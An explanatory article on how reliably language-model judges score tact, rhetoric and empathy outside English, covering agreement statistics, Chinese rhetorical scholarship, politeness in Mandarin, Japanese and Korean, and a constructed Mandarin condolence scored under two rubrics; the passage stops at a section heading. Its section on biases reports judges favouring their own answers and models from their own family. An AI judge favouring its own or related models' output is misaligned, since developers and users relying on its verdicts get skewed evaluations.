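# How reliably language models judge tact, rhetoric and empathy in languages other than English

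## How language models judge text and how their agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, used to score, rank or label text, usually text written by another language model. Paying people to read and judge thousands of replies is slow and expensive. Older automatic measures are cheap, but they count the words a reply shares with a reference answer, and two good replies to an open question may have almost no words in common.

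Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, compare chatbots' answers to 80 English questions. Its preferences matched those of human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. The practice then spread quickly, but mainly in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found that of 650 computational linguistics papers that mention LLM judges, only 33 concern multilingual settings or languages with little training data. There is much less evidence on whether a model can tell a tactful refusal from a curt one in Mandarin, or a consoling message from a merely correct one in Korean.

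### What goes into a judge and what comes out

The model receives a prompt containing the task (for instance, the customer's message that a reply had to answer), the text to assess, and normally a rubric of written criteria and score levels. Sometimes the prompt also includes a reference answer that someone has already established as good. The model then produces a score, a label, a ranking or a written assessment.

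Suppose a customer wants a refund that the shop cannot give. In pointwise judging, the prompt contains one refusal and asks for a tact score from 1 to 5. In pairwise judging, it contains two refusals and asks which is more tactful, with a tie allowed. Comparing every pair of chatbots takes 45 pairings for ten chatbots and 190 for twenty. Pointwise judging avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences between replies and that its scores may shift when the judge model changes. Small differences matter for tact because two acceptable refusals may differ by only one softening word.

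Public leaderboards, including one run by Zheng and colleagues, use these scores to rank models, and companies use them to test products. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented deployments, including one at the delivery firm DoorDash, which has used language models to evaluate its search results. Developers also train new models on judges' verdicts, a use that *FairJudge* (2026) lists alongside evaluation. The judge picks the better of two replies many thousands of times, and training makes the new model more likely to produce the kind of reply the judge preferred. If the judge often misjudges politeness in Japanese, the new model will probably learn the same errors.

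### Qualities without an answer key

Pragmatic quality is how well an utterance fits its situation, including what it implies, what it presupposes and how polite it is. Someone who answers "Are you coming on Friday?" with "My parents are in town" has declined without saying no. A judge that gives the reply a low score for irrelevance has missed the refusal.

Rhetorical quality is how well a text is arranged and worded for its purpose and readers. If two appeals for a flood fund contain the same facts, the one that opens with a stranded family will probably raise more money than the one that opens with the fund's legal status.

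Empathic communication is wording that acknowledges and responds to another person's feelings, whether or not the writer feels anything. Suppose a student writes that her father has died and she will miss a deadline. The reply "Extensions require form B" is accurate, but "I'm so sorry about your father. Form B can wait until you're back" also responds to her feelings.

People can check a model's verdict on a maths answer by solving the problem themselves, and a reference answer helps the model judge. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, showing the answers to each in two orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a worked solution in the prompt, it did so in 3. No one can write an equivalent solution for a condolence, because several wordings may be equally good, a phrase that suits a friend may insult a senior colleague, and competent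 speakers disagree. The available standard is how well the model's judgements match the ratings of a panel of people who know the language and the situation. Even the 2023 result for English is weak evidence about tact, rhetoric and empathy, because the experts gave a single overall preference that combined accuracy, relevance and creativity.

### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgements of the same text agree. Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is named after. A measure can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that reads 60 kilograms whoever stands on it.

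In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found that two judges gave consistent scores that agreed only weakly with people's (the title uses "reliability" for agreement with people). A version of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, wrote 300 replies to 100 questions, and nine people scored every reply from 0 to 100. Two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then scored each reply three times under one rubric. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of replies, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Yet their correlations with the average human score were 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no linear relation. For the 60 replies to writing tasks, the correlations were only 0.156 and 0.132. Llama's scores were more repeatable than Qwen's but further from the human scores, averaging 23 points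 too high.

The study is small and somewhat odd. Tiwari does not name the language of the questions, though it is probably English, given GPT-2's training data. The nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, which is surprisingly high for ratings of free text and raises the question of how they did the rating. The logical point still holds because it needs only one case, but 0.3 should not be quoted as what LLM judges achieve in general.

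Stronger judges can also give consistent verdicts that are biased by the order of the replies. Norman and colleagues tested 21 of them on English benchmarks in March and April 2026. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it chose the reply in its favoured position about 69% of the time. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a judge without this bias would have chosen each position 50% of the time.

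Besides being consistent, a good judge changes its verdict when the text changes in a way that matters. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities by editing scientific claims and having judges decide whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording or register, so the verdict ought to have stayed the same. Others made the claim broader or more confident, and human annotators confirmed that the right verdict had changed. Seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the right verdict.

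Chen and colleagues note that whether an edit is harmless depends on the criterion. A switch from formal to casual wording should affect a verdict on tone but not one on scientific caution. A developer who trains a judge to disregard register, even with good reason, could therefore make it worse at grading tact.

Statistics borrowed from educational testing can also mislead. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists for which he knew every correct verdict. He then computed KR-20, a coefficient that reflects how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so the middling value reflected the set of answers rather than the quality of the judge. In simulations that held the judge's error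 rate at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Zhu concludes that researchers need correct labels, or a study that varies the judge's instructions, to learn about the judge itself; for tact, the labels have to come from people.

### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters, either two people or a person and a language model, give the same label, such as "tactful" or "not tactful". It does not account for how often the raters would have agreed by chance.

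| | Rater B: tactful | Rater B: not tactful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: tactful | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Rater A: not tactful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 85 replies out of 100, which sounds good. But rater A calls 90% of the replies tactful and rater B calls 85% tactful. If each had handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "tactful" for 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 of the replies and both "not tactful" for 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015. Agreement by chance is therefore 0.78. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

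κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.07 / 0.22 ≈ 0.32

On a widely used verbal scale, a kappa of 0.32 counts as "fair", two bands below "substantial". It is this low because the raters agreed on only 5 of the 20 replies in the table that at least one of them called tactless. Tactless replies are presumably the ones a developer wants to catch. A judge that called every reply tactful would agree with rater A 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

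Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. Because nearly all the eyes passed, kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and failures were about equally common, the same 88% gave a kappa of 0.77. Similarly, if the tact example kept its 15 disagreements but its 85 agreements were split into 43 tactful and 42 not, kappa would rise from 0.32 to 0.70. A kappa from a set of mostly polite replies is therefore not comparable with one from a balanced set, and Kowalska and colleagues rightly call the verbal cut-offs somewhat arbitrary. Kappa also doesn't measure which rater is right.

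Ties also complicate pairwise tests. On the benchmark from the 2023 study, Norman and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human choices 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511. For all 21 judges, the two figures were 34 to 41 points apart. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, does not explain a gap this large, because with three possible verdicts and chance at one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78.

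Ties are the more likely cause, since the percentage leaves out every pair that the human rater called a tie. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time without ties and 66% with them, though the lower figure also counts verdicts as ties if they flipped when the order of the answers changed. If chance agreement is one third, 66% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49, close to what Norman and colleagues measured. Two good refusals will often be equally tactful, so a percentage that leaves out ties may greatly overstate how well a judge agrees with people.

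### Score scales, larger panels and rankings

Tact is usually a matter of degree, but plain kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as the same disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa fixes this by penalizing larger disagreements more, as *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography* explains for medical scales. Quadratic weights penalize a two-point gap four times as much as a one-point gap. The researcher chooses the weights, and the statistic does not test whether they suit the scale. Like plain kappa, weighted kappa compares only two raters.

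Fleiss' kappa extends chance correction to larger panels. Its basic form ignores the order of the labels, and it needs the same number of ratings for every item, so any item with a gap drops out. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and for ordered or numerical scales, and it handles missing ratings as long as each item has at least two. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, compared it with Fleiss' kappa in simulations. With complete data on unordered labels, the two gave practically identical results. With half the ratings missing at random, kappa was off by more than 20% in all three scenarios they tried, while alpha was off by less than 1%. Alpha is therefore the safer choice for a panel of native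 speakers who each rate part of a collection. But it summarises the whole panel in one number, so a single eccentric rater and general confusion can produce similar values.

Spearman correlation compares only rankings. It ranks the replies by human score and again by judge score, then measures how closely the two orders match. It ignores the level of the scores and the size of the gaps between them. If people give four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of ten and a judge gives them 6, 7, 8 and 10, Spearman correlation is a perfect 1. That judge would be good enough for a leaderboard, which needs only the order, but not for a company that blocks every reply scoring below 5, because all four replies would get through.

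The ordinary (Pearson) correlation in Tiwari's study also stays the same if a judge scores every text too high or too low by the same amount. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people could be 0.95 while its kappa was 0.45.

### How much agreement is enough

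Researchers usually compare a judge's agreement with qualified raters to how well those raters agree among themselves, a figure known as the human agreement benchmark. No fixed value of kappa marks a good judge, because people do not agree perfectly with one another either.

Han and colleagues compared 54 judges with human experts on an English task. Three trained experts compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801. Of the 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those agreed with the experts at least about as well as the experts agreed with one another. Claude Sonnet 4's average kappa with the experts was 0.768, slightly below the human average but within the normal spread.

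Han and colleagues' test had an answer key, and agreement of 0.42 would have been a clear failure there. But if the raters in a study of tact agree with one another at only 0.45, a judge that agrees with them at 0.42 is doing about as well as one more person on the panel. Low agreement among the raters is also a warning, because it may mean that people really disagree about the quality, that the rubric was vague, or that the wrong people were on the panel.

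The benchmark has to come from the same items as the judge's score, because almost any judge will score well on a test full of easy pairs. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two chatbots being compared widened.

A language model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other simply because it departs less often from the majority view, so a higher agreement rate doesn't show that it judges better. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, ties excluded. A simple model shows how such a gap can arise. If each person sides with the majority view nine times in ten, independently of the others, two people will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, while a judge that always gave the majority view would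 agree with each of them 90% of the time. Han and colleagues are rightly cautious about the four judges that scored above the human range in their test. Those judges may be more dependable than a person, or they may be oversimplifying judgements that ought to be complicated.

### Biases that distort the comparison

Position bias is a tendency to favour a reply because of where it appears in the prompt. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. By spring 2026 the bias had nearly disappeared in some judges but not in others. Norman and colleagues measured it at 0.2 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8 in GPT-5.4 and 19 in Qwen 3 8B. The standard remedy is to run both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts match.

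Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer replies regardless of their quality. In a 2023 study, researchers padded answers with a reworded copy of the answer's own list. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases, and GPT-4 in only 2. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges under the single English rubric they used. This may not hold for politeness, because the extra words are often what makes a refusal polite.

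Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect, and hiding the models' names did little to reduce it. Researchers dispute how much of this is real favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reports that correcting for the judge's own competence removed most of the apparent effect on a set of maths problems, though a clear preference remained on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Judges can also favour other models from their own family, as several studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found. This is a particular concern in languages that only a few models handle well, because the judge and the writer are more likely to be the same model or from the same family.

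## Defining tact, good style and empathy in the language being judged

A team that wants a judge for Mandarin replies will usually start by translating its English rubric. Criteria such as "states the main point early", "acknowledges the reader's feelings" and "avoids clichés" are easy to translate, but Mandarin readers may not want those things, or may want them in different places or to a different degree. Agreement statistics can't reveal this mismatch, because a human panel and a judge that both use a badly chosen rubric can agree almost perfectly about the wrong quality.

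It is just as easy to go wrong by basing the rubric on stereotypes about Chinese, such as the idea that it is always indirect. Much of that reputation goes back to a 1966 article.

### The claim that Chinese writing is indirect

Robert Kaplan taught English to foreign students at the University of Southern California and wanted to know why students with good grammar still wrote essays that their teachers found out of focus. In *Cultural Thought Patterns in Inter-Cultural Education*, Kaplan (1966) argued that each culture has its own way of ordering a paragraph. He described English paragraphs as moving directly, usually from a topic statement through its subdivisions and examples, and "some Oriental writing" as circling the subject, showing it from various sides without ever addressing it directly. His drawings of these two patterns, a straight line and a spiral, became famous.

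Kaplan's evidence was 598 English compositions by foreign students, 110 of them by native speakers of Mandarin. The only "Oriental" composition he prints is a few sentences on college education by a Korean student, whose English he admits was weaker than that of the other students he quotes. The article doesn't analyse any text written in Chinese. In a footnote, Kaplan limits "Oriental" to Chinese and Korean and explicitly excludes Japanese, but later accounts often omit this. For example, Zhu Yunxia's *Revisiting Relevant Approaches for the Study of Language and Intercultural Communication* (2008) lists Japanese among Kaplan's circular languages.

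Kaplan was more careful than his reputation suggests. He called for much more accurate descriptions before anyone built a system on his sketches, and he pointed out that Ezra Pound wrote circular paragraphs in English. According to Wang (1994), in *Writing Concepts in Chinese Writing Instruction*, he had retreated by 1987 to the weaker claim that every written language allows all of these patterns and cultures differ in which they prefer.

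The linguist John Hinds described the contrast differently, by how much interpretation is left to the reader. In writer-responsible prose, the writer must make the point and its connections clear, while readers of reader-responsible prose expect to work some of that out themselves. Wang reports that Hinds thought classical Chinese might be reader-responsible but classed modern Chinese, like English, as writer-responsible. If he was right, a judge of Mandarin business emails has no reason to score an email higher for being obscure.

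Wang partly disagrees, based on four Chinese composition textbooks published between 1943 and 1976 and an ancient work of criticism. According to these books, the main idea can come first, come last or go unstated, though accomplished writers prefer to put it last. The books also teach a direct opening, called "open the door to see the mountain", and an indirect one, called "placing the soldiers in ambush". One textbook's example of directness is an essay in memory of a man named Bethune, because its first sentence says who he was. Many English teachers would call that background. A criterion such as "opens directly" can therefore change meaning even when every word is translated correctly.

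### The four-part pattern and the eight-legged essay

People who expect indirectness in Chinese often cite qi-cheng-zhuan-he, a four-part pattern of (roughly) opening, development, turn and conclusion. Liu (2011), in *More Than Ba Gu Wen (Eight-Legged Essay) and Confucianism*, illustrates it with a well-known poem by Li Bai. Moonlight shines in front of the bed (qi), and the speaker takes it for frost (cheng). He raises his head to look at the moon (zhuan), then lowers it and thinks of home (he). The third line moves away from the frost, and the reason becomes clear only in the fourth. A judge told to penalise digression might mark down an essay built this way for its turn, even though the writer intended it.

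Still, the pattern is a poor basis for a general rule. Jordan, in *Rhetoric's Outliers in Second Language Writing*, dates the scheme to the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, so Li Bai, who died in 762, can't have used it to write the poem. Liu notes that scholars disagree on what the turn is and how much it influences Chinese writing. Ryuko Kubota, a critic of this line of research, suggested in 1997 that the same four parts might appear in the writing of native English speakers. That seems likely, since many newspaper columns introduce a subject, develop it, change direction and then return to it in the conclusion.

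The eight-legged essay, or baguwen, is an even worse guide. For centuries, candidates for the imperial civil service had to write it, with fixed sections and pairs of parallel passages, the "legs". Some researchers, including Kaplan, have blamed it for the way Chinese students write today. In *The Ba Gu Wen*, a chapter of their history of Chinese rhetoric, Kirkpatrick and Xu (2012) think this influence unlikely in mainland China, because the form takes time and skill to master and Kirkpatrick found no mention of it in a review of mainland composition textbooks. People now use the word "baguwen" for long writing that says nothing. A rubric that gave points for eight-legged structure would reward something many Chinese readers consider a fault.

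### Learners, rank, genre and period

The most damaging objection to the 1966 evidence is that it came from people writing in a second language. They were still learning English, so their writing may differ from good English for reasons unrelated to their first language. Bernard Mohan and Winnie Lo made this argument in 1985. They also found both deductive and inductive persuasion in classical and modern Chinese texts, and reported that many Hong Kong textbooks taught composition much as English ones did. The problem is worse for anyone building a judge, because essays that Chinese students wrote in English are very weak evidence of what makes a good reply in Mandarin from a fluent model.

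Critics also object to essentialism, which treats a culture as a fixed set of traits that all its members share. Liu warns that researchers who trace every oddity in a text to Confucius or collectivism produce stereotypes, because they stop asking about the task, the reader or the writer's schooling. Ulla Connor, a leading figure in the field, had concluded by 1996 that the traditional framework could no longer account for all the data.

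Rank explains much of what looks like national character. Zhu retells Andy Kirkpatrick's account of a constable in a Hong Kong police station who wanted a day off to take his mother to hospital. He told his expatriate officer that his mother was unwell, then that she had to go into hospital, then that it was on Thursday. The officer kept demanding to know what he wanted, and swore at him. The constable mumbled that it was nothing and left. He had put his reasons first to soften the request, and the officer didn't realize he was making one. A judge with the criterion "states the request in the first sentence" would also fail the constable for starting with his reasons.

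Kirkpatrick took such cases as evidence that Chinese discourse generally gives reasons before the conclusion. Zhu Yunxia accepts the pattern for requests to a superior but denies that it holds for Chinese as a whole. In her research, Chinese sales letters made their offer directly, because delay would lose the reader's interest. Official notices to subordinates did not put reasons first either, since that would weaken the authority behind the order. Chinese writing manuals call writing to superiors shangxing, to equals pingxing and to subordinates xiaxing.

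Kirkpatrick's later work with Xu, *The Literary Background and Rhetorical Styles*, comes close to this view. It includes a letter by Li Mi, a third-century official. The Jin emperor had just conquered Li Mi's state and wanted him at court. Li Mi wrote at length about his childhood, his gratitude and his 96-year-old grandmother, and only at the very end begged to stay at home. Giving his reasons first was the safe order for a man in his position. But Bao Shuya, declining the post of prime minister, thanked his king, said almost at once that he might not be up to governing, and then listed five ways in which another man was better. Wang Chong, a first-century philosopher, opened an essay by declaring that ghosts are the illusions of sick minds and argued for it afterwards. Kirkpatrick and Xu regard Wang Chong's order as unusual and deliberately provocative, so they still treat giving reasons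 first as the default, but not as a rule that writers have to follow.

The default may also have shifted. Chinese university textbooks recommend clear, explicit arguments, according to Kirkpatrick and Xu's *A Review of Contemporary Chinese University Writing (Course) Books*. One textbook recommends developing the themes of a deductive essay linearly, which is how Kaplan described English, but it also offers qi-cheng-zhuan-he as a possible structure. How far this comes from the West is disputed. *Conflation of rhetorical traditions*, a history of modern Chinese writing instruction, rejects Kirkpatrick's earlier claim that mainland students learn an "Anglo-American" style and describes a mixture of Western and Chinese traditions.

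A usable rubric has to name the kind of text, the relationship between writer and reader, and the period. For example, it should specify "a present-day email asking a department head for leave" rather than "Chinese writing", so that native speakers can say what a good one looks like.

### Parallelism, allusion and four-character idioms

English rubrics leave out some devices that are valued in Chinese, most clearly parallelism. Writers of pianwen, an ornate prose style at its height around the fifth and sixth centuries, matched phrases of four and six words and sometimes balanced the tones as well. The eight-legged essay pairs whole passages, called legs. In a prize-winning essay of 1529, one passage faults a philosopher who saw himself and not others, and the matching passage faults a rival who saw others and not himself. Under a rubric that says "avoid repetition", the second passage looks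 redundant, but a reader trained in the form takes the symmetry as part of the argument.

Yet Chinese writers have criticized parallelism for as long as others have admired it. The pianwen style departed from an older ideal of plain speech, and Han Yu (768–824) led a movement back towards plainness. Scoring more parallelism as better would mean siding with its admirers in this old dispute. A rater can reasonably ask whether the matched phrases sharpen a contrast or merely fill space.

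Allusions are hard to judge for a different reason, which is that their meaning lies outside the text. Near the end of his letter, Li Mi promises the emperor that after death he will "knot a clump of grass" for him. The phrase comes from an old story in which a dead man repays a kindness by knotting grass to trip his benefactor's enemy in battle. A rater who didn't know the story would not understand the promise and could reasonably mark the sentence as irrelevant.

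Chengyu, or Chinese idioms, often condense such a story into four characters. The chapter on textbooks gives two that teachers use about endings. "Tiger head, snake tail" describes an essay that starts strongly and ends weakly, and "adding feet to a drawing of a snake" describes one that continues after it should have ended. English style guides tell writers to avoid ready-made phrases, so a translated rubric may treat every idiom as a cliché. Chinese readers often take a well-chosen idiom as a sign of education, but they also notice when a writer uses too many. Counting idioms would be a poor way to measure this, because a model trained on the resulting scores would soon overuse them, even in delivery notices.

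### Face, modesty and forms of address

Most research on politeness starts from the anthropologist Penelope Brown and the linguist Stephen Levinson, who built a theory around face, the public self-image that people want to keep. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to be left free to act. A request intrudes on the hearer's freedom, and criticism hurts the hearer's standing, so speakers soften both. How much softening an act needs depends on three things, which Brown and Levinson add together:

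W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the threat to face, D the social distance between the two people, P the hearer's power over the speaker, and R how great an imposition the act is considered in that culture. Borrowing a friend's pen scores low on D, P and R. Asking a department head you hardly know to postpone a deadline scores high, so the request comes with apologies. The terms have no units, so the formula can guide thinking about tact but can't measure it. It shows why a rater can't judge the tact of a reply without knowing who wrote it to whom.

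Brown and Levinson present their theory as universal, though they allow cultures to differ in how they set the values. The Chinese linguist Gu Yueguo argued in 1990 that this was not enough for Chinese. Brown and Levinson treat an invitation as a possible threat because it puts pressure on the hearer, but Gu replied that Chinese speakers do not ordinarily hear offers and invitations that way. A host who asks three times is being warm, and a guest who declines twice before accepting is being modest. A criterion such as "leaves the reader free to refuse" makes sense for an English invitation but could lower the warm host's score in Chinese.

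Gu also described politeness as a set of norms that people hold each other to, rather than just a way to avoid offence. One norm is to lower oneself and raise the other person. A speaker asks for someone's guì xìng, "honourable surname", and the writer of a formal letter may call their own firm bì gōngsī, "our humble company". Another is to use the right form of address, which may be a job title, a kinship term for someone who is not a relative, or the respectful pronoun nín in place of nǐ. The wrong form can spoil an otherwise considerate message, much as du can in German where Sie is expected.

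According to later work cited in *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), social change has weakened the traditional expressions of respect, and Chinese speakers mostly convey respect without marking it explicitly. Yin, Wang and colleagues needed prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. They had native speakers refine the wording and then rank the results instead of relying on a theory, and they thought this step especially necessary for Chinese.

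In *The Mask of Civility*, Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026) assembled 100 Chinese dialogues to test models on politeness. One of their examples of real politeness comes from a television drama set at the imperial court, where a concubine tells the emperor that she is only a humble woman of the palace. The line suits the drama, but an office worker who wrote to her manager that way would be joking, and a judge that gave points for self-lowering might score the joke above a normal email.

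Polite forms can also carry an insult. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, a man arrives late at a barbecue restaurant and blames the traffic, and a friend tells him what an honour it is for the place that such a busy man has graced it. They call this mock politeness, a mismatch between polite wording and an impolite message. They define real politeness as whatever people in the situation evaluate as appropriate, considerate or good for the relationship. Because this definition doesn't rely on a list of forms, it doesn't count an insult as polite just because of its wording. Judging politeness this way is harder to automate than checking for honorifics, but it is the right thing to ask a panel to do.

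### Politeness in Japanese and Korean grammar

In Japanese and Korean, a writer must choose a degree of politeness in almost every sentence. Yin and colleagues describe three main kinds of keigo, the Japanese system of honorific language. Sonkeigo raises the other person's actions, kenjogo lowers the speaker's own actions towards that person, and teineigo makes the whole sentence formal. For the verb "go", a polite writer might use irassharu for a customer's visit, ukagau for her own visit to the customer, and ikimasu when nobody needs raising or lowering. If she uses irassharu for her own visit, she honours herself instead of the customer. The sentence still looks respectful, so a general impression of politeness is not enough to judge it.

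Korean marks respect for the listener in the ending of the verb. "Came" is wasseo to a close friend, wasseoyo in ordinary polite conversation and wasseumnida in a formal announcement. Grammars usually list six or so of these speech levels, several of which are now rare. A separate marker, -si-, shows respect for the person the sentence is about. You would say osyeosseo to tell a friend that your grandmother has come, which honours your grandmother and stays casual with the friend.

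A single 1-to-5 score for "polite tone" can't cover all of this. A rubric for Korean needs at least separate questions about politeness toward the listener, respect for the person being discussed, and whether the speech level stays consistent throughout the message. Native speakers agree that many of these errors are mistakes, so it is easier to test judges on them than on most matters of tact.

More formal language is not always better. Between close friends, a sudden switch to formal Korean can sound cold or angry. Matching the customer's tone is common advice in English, but it would be wrong in Japanese shops, where, as Yin and colleagues point out, staff nearly always answer in honorific language even when the customer speaks casually.

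### How people comfort one another

Empathy has no grammatical markers comparable to honorifics. Communication researchers often rank comforting messages by how person-centred they are, a scale associated with the American researcher Brant Burleson. Messages that deny the feeling, such as "it isn't worth being upset about", rank lowest. Those that distract the person or explain the problem away rank in the middle. The highest-ranked messages acknowledge the feeling and give the person room to talk about it.

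When Burleson and colleagues had Chinese and American students rate such messages, both groups preferred the ones at the top, though the Chinese students were generally more tolerant of messages that steered away from the feeling. The shared preference makes it hard to claim that acknowledging feelings is a purely Western taste. In comparisons with Japanese students, Americans leaned more towards comfort and encouragement and the Japanese more towards practical help with the problem. So giving advice may deserve a penalty in one language and not in another. These studies mostly asked students to imagine everyday setbacks such as a failed exam, so the findings may not apply to something as serious as a death in the family.

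It isn't safe to assume that collectivist cultures restrain emotion because they value harmony, though this is the usual explanation for such differences. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that suggests East Asian cultures prize calm states more and Western cultures excited ones, which fits the explanation. But it also describes an earlier human study with a conflicting result. In that study, 598 European American and Latin American participants rated how strongly they would express twelve emotions in four everyday situations. The Latin Americans, whose cultures researchers usually class as collectivist, said they would express more emotion overall. They leaned towards emotions that tie people together, such as friendliness, while European Americans leaned towards those that set a person apart, such as pride. The study had no Chinese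 participants and didn't cover comforting someone, so it isn't evidence of how a Mandarin condolence should sound.

### One condolence scored with two rubrics

The following case is constructed, including the scores. Ms Lin's father has died. She has told her team that she will be away and that a project is unfinished. A slightly younger colleague writes back:

| Mandarin | Close gloss | Natural English |
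|---|---|---|
| 林姐，惊闻伯父离世，我非常难过。 | Elder-sister Lin, shocked-to-hear uncle leave-world, I very sad. | Lin, I was shocked to hear that your father has passed away. I'm so sad. |
| 请节哀，多保重身体。 | Please restrain-grief, more take-care-of body. | My condolences. Please look after yourself. |
| 项目我先接着，您安心陪家人，不用回复。 | Project I for-now take-over, you (respectful) with-easy-mind accompany family, no-need reply. | I'll take over the project for now. Be with your family, and don't worry about replying. |

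In Chinese, "elder sister" is a common way to address an older female colleague, and "uncle" is a polite term for a friend's father. Jié'āi, literally "restrain grief", is the standard phrase of condolence, and people don't hear it as an order.

Each criterion below is worth 0, 1 or 2 points. The left rubric is a typical English one, translated and applied literally. The right rubric covers the same six matters in terms that suit a condolence between Mandarin-speaking colleagues.

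| Matter | Translated English rubric | Score | Rubric written for Mandarin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings | Names the reader's emotion | 0 | Recognises the grief, by name or by a customary phrase | 2 |
| Response to grief | Never asks the reader to hold emotion back | 0 | Does not belittle the loss or hurry the mourning | 2 |
| Set phrases | Avoids stock expressions | 0 | Set phrases suit the relationship, and something personal goes with them | 1 |
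| Advice | Gives no advice unless asked | 1 | Any advice expresses concern rather than correction | 2 |
| Help | Offers concrete help and demands nothing | 2 | Offers concrete help and demands nothing | 2 |
| Tone | Is warm and respectful | 2 | Form of address and word for death suit the relationship | 2 |
| Total | | 5 | | 11 |

Most of the gap comes from the phrase jié'āi. It loses the message points on the first three rows of the left-hand rubric because a literal reader sees a stock instruction to suppress emotion instead of the name of a feeling. Under the right-hand rubric, the same phrase earns full marks twice, though the message still loses a point because it contains nothing about Lin's father or what he meant to her. The help row gets the same score under both rubrics, and that criterion already works, so there is no reason to rewrite it.

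The scores in the tone row are equal here, but they would not be for every message. Suppose the colleague had written nǐ bà sǐ le, "your dad died". The English is blunt but grammatical, and it could pass in a kind message between friends. In Mandarin, using the bare word sǐ to a grieving senior colleague is shocking. A judge given only "warm and respectful" might notice this, or might let the offer of help outweigh it. The right-hand criterion specifies what to check.

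None of this proves that 11 is the correct score. Younger readers may find jié'āi perfunctory, and a panel of Lin's actual colleagues could well agree on 8. An 11 in Mandarin also may not mean the same as an 11 for an English condolence, and checking whether it does takes a separate statistical test.

A Mandarin rubric would look more culturally informed but be worse if it required a four-character idiom, a humble reference to the writer, an indirect opening and no explicit emotion words. Each of these has some basis in scholarship on Chinese, but requiring them turns them into stereotypes. The message above announces the death in its first sentence and says outright that the writer is sad, and both seem quite natural between colleagues. A close friend might go further and write that Lin must be heartbroken and can ring at any hour, and a rubric with these requirements would mark that message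 down as un-Chinese.

The same rubric would overrate a message that contained only jié'āi shùnbiàn, the full four-character version of the phrase, and a question about when the report will be ready, because the message uses the idiom and stays restrained by avoiding emotion words. Before collecting any scores, rubric writers can use pairs like this to check each criterion, by asking native speakers for a good reply that breaks it and a bad reply that satisfies it. If the speakers easily think of both, the criterion probably describes a habit some speakers have, and it should be turned back into a question about what the message does for the recipient.

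## Choosing the people whose judgements serve as the standard

Suppose Ms Lin's colleagues would give the condolence 8 points out of 12 and a panel of retired teachers would give it 11. A judge that gives it 8 agrees exactly with the colleagues but is three points below the teachers. A judge's measured agreement with people therefore depends on which people the researchers recruited. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* recommends that researchers report which population their raters represent, how well the raters know the language and what expertise they have. It also describes a team that built a dialogue judge for five languages, including Chinese, but compared it with people only in English.

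### Native speakers, experts and the public

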